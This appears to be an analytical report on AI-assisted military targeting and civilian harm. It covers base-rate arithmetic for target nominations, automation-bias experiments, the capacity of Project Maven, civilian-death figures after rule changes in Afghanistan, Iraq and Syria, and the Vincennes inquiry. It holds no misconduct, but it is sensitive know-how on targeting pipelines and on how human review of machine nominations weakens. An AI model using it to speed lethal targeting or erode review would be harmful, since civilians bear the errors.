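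In a hypothetical example, a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military. If "60 percent correct" means that the program classifies 60 percent of each group correctly, it flags 600 military vehicles and 3,600 civilian ones, so 86 percent of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If it means that the program finds 60 percent of the military vehicles and rarely flags civilian ones, most of the vehicles it flags are military.

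| What "60 percent correct" could mean | Wrong nominations if 1 vehicle in 10 is military | Wrong nominations if half are military |
|---|---|---|
| The program sorts 60 percent of each group correctly | 86% | 40% |
| It flags 60 percent of military vehicles and 1 percent of civilian ones | 13% | 2% |
| 60 percent of the vehicles it flagged were military, in a test where 1 in 10 was | 40% | 7% |

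All these programs could truthfully carry the same label. Better accuracy doesn't remove the problem either. Analysts who sorted 84 percent of each group correctly would flag 840 military and 1,440 civilian vehicles in the first setting, so 63 percent of their nominations would be wrong. When real targets are rare, even a modest error rate among civilian vehicles can produce more false nominations than true ones.

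Some American planners apply the same arithmetic to the opposite case. Manson has heard the argument that the forces could accept weaker algorithms in a war over the western Pacific than in a city. Once commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea, nearly everything still there is hostile, so p in the formula is close to 1 and a program only has to detect that something is there. This reasoning is sound, but only if the fishing boats have actually left.

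The 2024 figures therefore can't yield an error rate for Maven's nominations. An army could calculate one if it recorded h, f and p for each place where it uses the software and knew which strikes the software contributed to. When Airwars asked about an American strike in Iraq in 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether the strike had AI support.

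### Tests of planning software

Targeting software also plans attacks, and the Air Force tested that function in a 2025 experiment called DASH-2. Human staff and AI tools each matched the available aircraft and weapons to a list of targets and planned the strikes in detail. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the ten would have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who presented the results, described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In an earlier round, the Air Force had reported a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools for DASH-2, and Claude expected later versions to do better.

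Finding subtle errors takes expertise and time, which reduces the gain in speed. Human staff needed a little over five minutes to write each plan. If checking a plan takes a quarter as long as writing one, checking ten would take about 13 minutes. The staff would still have ten checked plans in less time than they had needed to write three. But the 400-fold increase in speed reported in headlines applies only to unchecked plans.

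Large language models have a similar supporting role in Maven. According to Manson, computer vision still finds the targets in images, and the language models speed up the steps around it. They may therefore affect misidentification less through their own errors than through the number of nominations that reach a reviewer in a day.

### People who follow wrong advice

The easiest way to measure automation bias is to give people wrong advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play drone operators and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot,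 either physically present or projected on a screen, gave a second opinion. The researchers did not tell participants that the robot's opinions were random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

Participants' first identifications were correct 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy dropped to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. In 61.9 percent of these rounds, their decision on whether to kill went against their first identification. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

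The participants kept some judgement of their own. The published figures imply that they reversed roughly 72 percent of their wrong answers and 53 percent of their right ones. If they had reversed answers regardless of what they remembered, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. They were also more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", a tendency that is safer for civilians than the reverse.

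Uncertainty seems to have driven the effect. Participants' confidence in their first answers averaged 55 out of 100, with 66 among those who resisted the robot and 49 among those who gave way. Those who gave way were no more confident after following it. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and participants in a second experiment trusted the most human-like version only modestly more than the least human-like one.

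Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military recognition and a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

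Their main finding is that reliance on the algorithm varied with people's prior background in AI. Those with the least background were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The result for people with the most background is probably the least certain. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so "the most background" mostly means familiarity and experience with AI rather than understanding of it.

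Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. On the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible on the screen, the civilians followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent.

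Those percentages understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because they appear to include rounds in which the advice was correct. The numbers of trials, 1,592 and 516, are about what one would expect for all the easy rounds with AI advice, and roughly half of that advice was correct. A separate analysis in the paper covers only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusts for age, sex and several other differences. In that analysis, the rates were 18.2 percent for the civilians and 8.3 percent for the cadets, still about a twofold difference.

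"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of the civilians. In the practice rounds they averaged 52 percent on a question with two possible answers, which is close to guessing, while the cadets averaged 77 percent. Someone who can't do the task has good reason to take the advice of a system that the researchers describe as thoroughly tested. But the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft probably isn't the whole explanation.

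Wrong advice changed people's answers far more often in the drone simulation than in the aircraft task. Part of the difference arose because in some aircraft rounds the participant's first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice agreed with it, so there was nothing to change. The tasks also differed in the evidence available, since drone operators had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against, while people judging aircraft could look again at the wings and tail. This suggests that in a targeting cell it matters a good deal whether the screen shows a reviewer the original images and reports or just the nomination.

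### People who reject good advice

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their ResQu model on people and found an error in the opposite direction. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory quality inspectors. They had to reject "defective" rectangles, which were taller on average than the others, while a red or green light showed a machine's verdict. The experimenters controlled how well participants could tell the two groups apart by changing how much their heights overlapped. Each student completed 100 trials with a good machine and 100 with a poor one, winning and losing points.

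"Good" means a sensitivity of 2.3 and "poor" means a sensitivity of 1. On the model's scale from 0 to 100 percent, the table compares the responsibility of an ideally rational person with the responsibility shown by the students' choices.

| Participant | Machine | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
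| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except when a poor inspector had a good machine. Those students should have relied almost entirely on the light, but they overestimated their own eyesight and kept intervening. Their combined sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have reached by always following it.

In targeting, the consequences of such distrust depend on the reviewer's powers. If reviewers can only cancel nominations, an unjustified objection makes the army miss a target but kills no bystanders. If they can also add targets or change "civilian" to "military", their overconfidence can cause misidentifications that the software would have avoided.

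Douer and Meyer also asked the students to rate how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. With the good machine, poor inspectors rated their responsibility at 2.5 and good inspectors at 3.9. With the poor machine, the ratings were 4.3 and 4.9. Once rescaled, these ratings came close to the measured values. The students could tell roughly when they were contributing little, which lends some weight to reviewers' accounts of their own role in real targeting cells.

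Distrust also appears in military settings. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military moral decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none of those with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the tool off before it could help. What people write about a machine's moral authority may not reliably predict what they do when it identifies a blurred shape as a missile launcher.

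Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, much more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably overstate the distrust. About half of the advice was correct, so they would mean that people turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes everyone whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

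### Time, explanations and training

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, the usual explanation for careless review. They treat its effect on automation bias as well established by earlier research. Their harder rounds cut participants' time from 10 seconds to 7 and also hid some of the aircraft's features, so either change could explain a rise in errors.

The drone simulation suggests that time is not enough. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final image for as long as they liked, and they still deferred to a random adviser in most disagreements. More time would not have helped, because the image no longer showed the symbol they needed. A longer review of a nomination may be equally useless if the reviewer has only the file that produced the nomination. Time helps when the reviewer can use it to get more information, such as by opening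 an older image or calling the analyst who made the entry.

Explanations of the software's output have mixed effects. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "vehicle pattern consistent with ammunition depot" might therefore make a wrong nomination more persuasive without giving the reviewer a new way to check it.

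The order in which the interface presents information probably matters too. In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice. A reviewer in a targeting cell normally starts with the machine's nomination and looks for reasons to reject it. Answering first resembles the independent verification that seems to reduce bias, so these reviewers may well do worse than the experiments indicate.

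The West Point comparison is the best evidence that training helps, though it is not very strong. Cadets choose a military career, and the academy selects them. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT and similar tools had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference. In their adjusted analysis, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores also had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice. If the cadets' courses on AI had protected them, one might expect people who knew more about AI to do better in general. Perhaps the cadets did better because of military habits of checking, or because they took the exercise more seriously.

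The cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The matched civilians made almost no distinction between the two descriptions. Adjusting trust to reported reliability is good practice when the reports are true, but when a programme office overstates its software's accuracy, well-trained officers may be the ones who respond most to the claim.

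### Whether poor review is a separate cause

If reviewers approve a wrong target nomination, an inquiry can list human review as a cause alongside the software. But the experiments suggest that the software and the reviewers' orders cause much of what reviewers do.

In the factory task, the same students had lower measured responsibility with the good machine than with the poor one. It fell from 77 to 46 percent for poor inspectors and from 85 to 60 percent for good inspectors. The machine's quality accounted for roughly 43 percent of the variation in measured responsibility, and the participant's own ability for roughly 10 percent. Those proportions are specific to the machines and the two levels of ability that Douer and Meyer chose.

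Reviewers can also follow a machine for good reasons and still approve an error. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) analyzes a case from an Israeli dairy. A sensor signals when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and the operator then flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and gives a false signal, and the operator ruins a tank of milk. The other 99.975 percent of alerts are true. Operators estimated that their unaided judgment of whether a tank was empty would be right nine times out of ten. At that accuracy, even when an operator believes the tank is full after an alert, the chance that it is empty is 99.775 percent.

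Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The best policy is always to flush, so the operator's causal responsibility in the ResQu model is zero. Yet when the researchers described a ruined tank to five people at the dairy, the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all blamed the operator heavily, and only a control-room operator disagreed. The sample is very small, but the pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

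The same calculation shows how orders can produce poor review without any bias. Suppose one nomination in 100 is wrong and a second check would expose it. The check is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 99 times as bad as delaying a correct one. For a depot that has been in place for years, a day's delay does almost no harm, so the check is clearly justified. For a rocket launcher that is about to fire, a commander could reasonably skip it. But if commanders treat every target as urgent, reviewers who follow their priorities will skip checks on the depot as well. The approvals will look like automation bias in the record, although the reviewers are weighing delay against the risk of a wrong strike as they were ordered to.

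If an army's standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the senior levels that wrote the procedures, not to the individual operator's psychology.

The effect of pace also depends on staffing. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. At the higher rate, the ten reviewers in the earlier staffing example would have less than a minute and a half for each target. Manson reports that commanders still make the final decision but that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Hiring more reviewers would allow more time for each target, but it would reduce the staff savings that are part of the software's appeal. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024),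 which reports that 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that software does better, but some might also have recognised a building that should not have been targeted.

Better software can also weaken review. According to an earlier research review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people make significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. If better software makes only 20 errors and the reviewers, now less alert, catch 40 percent of them, 12 get through. The software's errors have fallen by four-fifths, but wrong strikes have fallen by only two-fifths. If the reviewers stop catching any errors,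 20 get through, as many as with the original software.

Biased software can keep influencing people's judgments after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had classified images with the help of a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took it away. The errors didn't fade over the following trials, and they spread to ambiguous images. An investigator who tested such a reviewer without the software would find a human error and probably miss that it came from the software.

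Reviewers' selection, training and attitudes also affect how they respond to the machine. The cadets and the civilians received the same advice under the same time limits, and the cadets accepted wrong advice about half as often. In the drone simulation, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often than others who had heard the same random opinions. On the evidence so far, though, changing the machine or what people are told about it can alter review at least as much as these differences between people do. A reviewer's mistake may therefore be a necessary cause of harm even when trying to change the reviewer is a poor way to prevent it.

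### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

None of the participants' decisions could hurt anyone. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The factory inspectors received about $12 and a chance at a further prize. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they also bring fatigue, fear and pressure from superiors for results. Holbrook and colleagues say they designed their task to create a sense of grave consequences, not to imitate military target identification.

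The experimenters also chose how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiments, and the robot's opinions were random. If most real nominations are correct, reviewers go for long stretches with no errors to catch, which is when people seem to be least alert. These experiments could therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in a real queue. An army could measure that share directly by deliberately adding false nominations, known as seeded errors, to the queue.

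The frequency of real targets matters in a similar way. In the factory task, 40 percent of items were defective, and a red light from the good machine was right 82 percent of the time. If only one item in 100 were defective, the same machine's red light would be right about 6 percent of the time. People who face that many false alarms may learn to ignore the light, while people who see mostly correct alarms may stop looking at the rectangles. Results from a study with one fixed proportion of targets can't be used to predict how people will respond in a city or at an airbase.

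Another difference is that these experiments mostly test mistakes in recognition, such as misjudging the shape of a wing or the length of a rectangle, where participants have some evidence independent of the advice. The cadets who resisted bad advice about aircraft 92 percent of the time, for example, could look at the aircraft. Reviewers who work from the same outdated database entry as the program may have no such evidence. The experiments don't measure how often reviewers catch an error when their only evidence is the incorrect record.

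## Civilian deaths before and after changes in the rules

Civilian deaths before and after a change in an army's rules give some idea of what rules and human review do without AI. Unlike laboratory experiments, which keep participants' orders fixed, armies change their orders, sometimes in the middle of a war. American commanders tightened the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2009 and loosened them in 2017. In December 2016, the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria began letting lower-ranking commanders approve certain strikes. People did most of the targeting in all three cases, because Project Maven began only in 2017.

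Total deaths are not enough for this comparison, because

civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

and looser rules can raise both. An officer who no longer needs a general's approval may strike more often, and may also accept more risk each time.

### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal took command of NATO and US forces in Afghanistan in June 2009 and issued a new directive on 2 July. It restricted air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds, according to *Air Power in Afghanistan* (2014), a report by AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence. Troops could still defend themselves, but the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that they had to break off a fight with the Taliban if continuing it meant calling in artillery or aircraft that would endanger civilians.

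Military statistics show that aircraft dropped 1,211 bombs and other munitions in McChrystal's first three months, against 2,366 in the same months of 2008. Civilian deaths fell less sharply. The *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009*, from the UN mission in the country (UNAMA), attributed 596 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces, 28 percent fewer than in 2008. Air attacks caused 359 of them. *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites an earlier UN count of 200 deaths from 40 air strikes in the first half of the year. If that count was not later revised, air attacks killed about 159 civilians in the second half, a fifth fewer than in the first.

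A single strike can make up a large share of totals this small. In September 2009, an air strike in Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked killed 142 people, according to AOAV. Depending on how many were civilians, the strike could account for much of the civilian deaths in the second half.

Deaths per strike are harder to work out, partly because a "strike" is not a fixed unit. The Air Force recorded 222 air strikes in July 2009, up from 156 in July 2008, but 369 bombs, rockets and strafing runs, down from 752. If both months had killed the same number of civilians, deaths per strike would have fallen by 30 percent and deaths per weapon would have doubled.

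Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, had access to better data. They work at CNA, a research organisation that includes the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses, and CNA analysed NATO's casualty records during the war. They report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year of the changes and kept falling, and that harm per operation also fell where they could measure it. CNA had helped shape the new rules, so it was partly judging its own work.

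Earlier guidance, issued in 2007 and 2008, failed to stop the deadliest incidents, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute this to commanders' assumption that civilians were dying near genuine targets. In about half the incidents, however, the target itself was civilian, and a rule about how close a bomb may fall to a house does not protect people whom the pilot mistakes for fighters.

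Some restrictions backfired. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few hit civilians, but this removed one of the few ways to warn an approaching driver, and civilian harm rose overall.

### The 2017 loosening in Afghanistan

In 2017 the Trump administration relaxed the rules for air strikes on the Taliban. Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress in October that aircraft could now strike Taliban fighters who were not close to Afghan or American troops. Khan (2021) reported in the New York Times article *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* that authority to approve strikes also moved further down the chain of command in many cases.

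The political scientist Neta Crawford, writing for Brown University's Costs of War project, calculated that American and allied air strikes killed 330 percent more Afghan civilians in 2019 than in 2016, and attributed the rise to the new rules. The US military called the study one-sided and said it relied on disputed data (Gul 2020, *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*).

Civilian deaths rose by 330 percent, to 4.3 times their earlier number. Air Force summaries record 1,337 weapons released over Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019, about 5.6 times as many. Deaths per weapon therefore fell by roughly a fifth.

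Civilian deaths per strike can fall under looser rules even as more civilians die, so a lower rate doesn't show that the looser rules were safer. Suppose that under strict rules an air force makes 100 strikes, all in support of troops under fire, and kills 20 civilians. Looser rules then add 300 strikes on remote camps, which kill 30 more. Deaths per strike fall from 0.2 to 0.125, but the original strikes are no safer. The rate measures how risky the average strike is, so the total is also needed to count the people who died because a rule permitted more strikes.

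### Delegated approval in Iraq and Syria

The coalition fighting the Islamic State delegated approval of certain strikes to battlefield commanders in December 2016, after the first phase of the battle for Mosul. Colonel Joseph Scrocca, a coalition spokesman, told the monitoring group Airwars that the aim was to respond faster to Iraqi troops and that this was "not a change to rules of engagement". But the rules in the broad sense include who may approve an attack. The decision came a month before Donald Trump took office, so it can't have been his policy.

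Airwars (2018) and Airwars (2019) estimate how many civilians coalition air and artillery strikes probably killed each year. The rates in the last column are based on these estimates.

| Year | Coalition strikes | Civilians probably killed | Deaths per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,779 | 1,243–1,904 | 16–24 |
| 2017 | 11,573 | 3,923–6,102 | 34–53 |
| 2018 | 3,593 | 821–1,712 | 23–48 |

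Airwars later raised the estimate for 2017 to between 4,205 and 6,472, or 36 to 56 deaths per 100 strikes.

The extra strikes explain only a small part of the rise in civilian deaths in 2017. If each strike had stayed as deadly as in 2016, the increase in strikes would have added about 600 deaths to the minimum estimate, which actually rose by 2,680. In Iraq, the coalition carried out 28 percent fewer strikes than the year before, but the minimum death toll rose by 87 percent. The rate rose from about 13 to 34 deaths per 100 strikes in Iraq and from about 20 to 34 in Syria.

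In January 2018, Airwars wrote that the toll suggested in part that the new administration had scaled back protections for civilians. A year later, it judged the phase of the war a much more likely explanation, because the battles for Mosul and Raqqa took place in cities full of trapped civilians. It noted that the minimum toll for 2018, after both battles had ended, was close to the minimum tolls for 2015 and for the part of 2016 before the assault on Mosul.

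That argument relies on total deaths, but the coalition carried out fewer than half as many strikes in 2018 as in 2016. Deaths per strike fell from their peak but stayed well above the 2016 level. Delegated approval could be one reason they stayed high. Another is that the last strikes of 2018 hit the few crowded towns that the Islamic State still held.

### What else changed at the same time

A before-and-after comparison can show whether deaths rose or fell when the rules changed, by how much, and whether the number of strikes or the deaths per strike changed. It measures the effect of the rules only if nothing else that affects deaths changed in the same period.

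Whatever leads commanders to change the rules may also affect the death toll. McChrystal's directive followed a deadly incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009, and deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway after such an unusually bad month. The coalition delegated strike approval because of its experience in East Mosul, shortly before its Iraqi allies attacked the denser western half of the city. Israel issued its order loosening limits on 7 October 2023, the day the war began, so there is no comparable period before it.

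Besides rule changes, urban fighting is the strongest explanation for the changes in civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, because the number of civilians nearby can change faster than any rule. In September 2018 the coalition tripled its strikes in Syria, yet Airwars recorded fewer likely civilian deaths than in any other month of the four-year war, possibly because most people had already left the towns under attack. Between November and December 2018, the minimum estimate fell from about 35 civilian deaths per 100 strikes to about 10, with no announced change in the rules. Airwars warned that local reporting may have broken down in December, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

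The move into cities doesn't account for all the civilian deaths, though. Airwars counted at least 314 in Syria in March 2017, nearly all of them in Raqqa province, when the fighting was still in the villages and small towns around Raqqa city.

The Islamic State's tactics also contributed to civilian deaths. Its fighters twice ordered Qusay Saad's family to move during the battle for East Mosul, the second time into an abandoned school with two other families. American forces bombed the school in January 2017, believing it held four fighters, and killed eight civilians, including Saad's wife and two of the couple's children. The supply of weapons also mattered. In Mosul in 2016, an officer saved more precise munitions for other strikes, and a bomb meant for one car hit three cars and killed three civilians. But better weapons don't necessarily reduce deaths. Lewis told Khan that the military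 used its precision to make attacks it might not have attempted before, such as in city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians.

Counts of civilian deaths can differ by more than any plausible effect of the rules. According to The Intercept's *Civilian Casualties Soared in Iraq and Syria in 2017* (2018), the coalition acknowledged 841 civilian deaths in 29,070 strikes, or about 3 deaths per 100 strikes, while Airwars's estimates for the campaign were between 21 and 32 per 100. Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 strikes on the ground in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. Khan told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that this was 31 times the official rate.

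In December 2016, the same month it delegated strike approval, the coalition also set up a permanent team to assess civilian casualties. Better counting could therefore have produced some of the increase in the coalition's own figures. Comparisons are more reliable when one organisation counts both periods in the same way, as Airwars largely did. However, Airwars' estimates for 2017 leave out at least 4,514 deaths in Iraq that it could not assign to one side.

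Because a fall in deaths can have many explanations, it helps to check whether deaths fell only in the situations that a rule covered. The 2009 directive was mainly about residential compounds. Lewis and Ilachinski found that forces then took more care with compounds but kept bombing gatherings of people in the open until later guidance covered those too. The strike on the Kunduz tankers fits this pattern. A change in enemy tactics or in how deaths were counted would be unlikely to match the directive's wording so closely, so this pattern is better evidence that the rules had an effect than the fall in total deaths is.

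CNA could see such patterns because it reviewed the figures every month. In January 2011 it noticed that several types of operation were harming civilians more often and alerted headquarters, which changed its procedures. The rates then came back down. The Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare, but has since reduced that staff.

### How often the target was wrong

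Lewis and Ilachinski used about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, mostly from US operations, to work out how each kind of harm happens. They found that misidentification explained about half the incidents in Afghanistan, a figure that later writers on AI targeting tend to quote. In examples from CNA (2018), troops in an area where insurgents attacked every day mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and after a firefight a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant.

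The figure has limits. As these examples show, it covers checkpoints and gunfights as well as air strikes, and many of the mistakes came from soldiers who had to decide quickly whether someone was about to attack them. It is also a share of harmful incidents, so it doesn't measure how often operations went wrong.

Procedures and equipment caused some of these misidentifications. Troops at checkpoints used green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Some drivers took green to mean go, and the troops fired when the cars kept coming. In Iraq, US forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties in confrontations at checkpoints and around convoys in the first half of 2005. The number dropped significantly after US forces changed their tactics that summer.

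For Khan's investigation, The New York Times obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact point of impact as well as survivors and witnesses.

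| Factor in the deaths | In the military's records | At the sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| People entering the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |

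Casualties here include the injured. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a strike can have several causes.

The gap between 4 and 17 percent probably has more to do with the investigations than with the strikes. Someone who reviews a video after a strike can notice a passer-by walking into the frame. But if the crew mistook a family for fighters, the record lists the dead as enemies, and the case may never count as civilian harm. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lewis and a colleague warned that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators made one site visit and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice.

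Whether civilian deaths are classed as collateral damage or misidentification can depend heavily on who investigates, as it did after the July 2016 strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. American forces reported killing 85 fighters at three "staging areas". After their own inquiry, they concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed" with the fighters might have died, which would make the deaths collateral damage. Khan found that more than 120 villagers had been killed in four houses where they were sheltering. The survivors said there was no sign that fighters had been near any of the houses. If they are right, the whole attack was a misidentification.

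At the sites that reporters visited, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance as in urgent ones. Some planned strikes relied on old information, an error that does not require software. In March 2017 the coalition attacked two supposed headquarters in the Syrian town of Tabqa, relying for each on a single report that was months old. It had one minute of video of the first building and less than two minutes of the second. These and two related strikes killed at least 10 civilians.

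Commanders seem to have rarely accepted civilian harm knowingly. Lewis and Ilachinski write that in most of the cases they reviewed, nobody had expected civilian harm when approving the attack. This restricts how much harm a casualty limit can prevent, because it only stops strikes whose predicted death toll exceeds it. The Dutch air force, for example, only carried out strikes expected to kill no civilians. In June 2015 it bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after American planners had reworked the attack until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The limit did not stop the strike because the model failed to account for the explosives inside the factory and the displaced families living in abandoned houses nearby. As many as 70 people died.

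CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* found that in most of the incidents it analysed, forces had gaps in their knowledge of the civilian environment. For example, they failed to notice bystanders or to recognise humanitarian work. Armies collect far more data on the enemy than on nearby civilians.

### A baseline for AI-assisted strikes

When people chose the targets, misidentification occurred in between about a sixth and a half of harmful incidents in the two best collections of cases. If a strike planned with AI hits a school or a family car, the misidentification alone is not evidence of a software fault, because people made the same mistakes when they relied on drone video and old reports and had a strong expectation of what they would find.

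A rate per strike would be more useful than a share of incidents, and combining Khan's two samples gives a very rough one. If one strike in five killed a civilian and 17 percent of harmful strikes involved misidentification, about 3.4 strikes in 100 killed civilians through misidentification. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the samples cover different places and reporters did not choose the second at random.

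Suppose the misidentification rate for AI-assisted strikes in similar conditions were 5 in 100. The software would have made targeting clearly worse, but people working without it would still have made about two-thirds as many misidentifications. The software would account for only the remaining third if it had added errors without preventing any. If it had also prevented some of the old errors, it would have caused a larger share of the misidentifications, and an investigator could not tell which ones from the rates alone.

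## Official inquiries into earlier accidents with automated weapons and target databases

Investigators cannot find out what went wrong in an attack without a record of what the machine showed and what people did with that information. They have had unusually good records of a few older accidents. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one. None of these systems used machine learning, but in each case people either trusted wrong information from a computer or database, or misread correct information.

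### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

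The ship's Aegis combat system recorded radar data and many of the crew's button presses. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, used these recordings to establish that the aircraft had climbed steadily to 13,500 feet at about 380 knots and had sent only a civilian identification code. One crew member clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

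In the Pentagon's first account, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Iranian airliner was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, losing height and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradict all three. Sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered the aircraft climbing, but without the tapes there would have been only the conflicting accounts of two crews.

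The F-14 label came from a brief reading on the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft by radio and reads the code its transponder sends back. The identification supervisor saw and announced a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which operators had to adjust by hand. Fogarty found that the supervisor had left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from there. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor made the error, but equipment that automatically followed the selected aircraft would have prevented it. Fogarty recommended looking into such a change.

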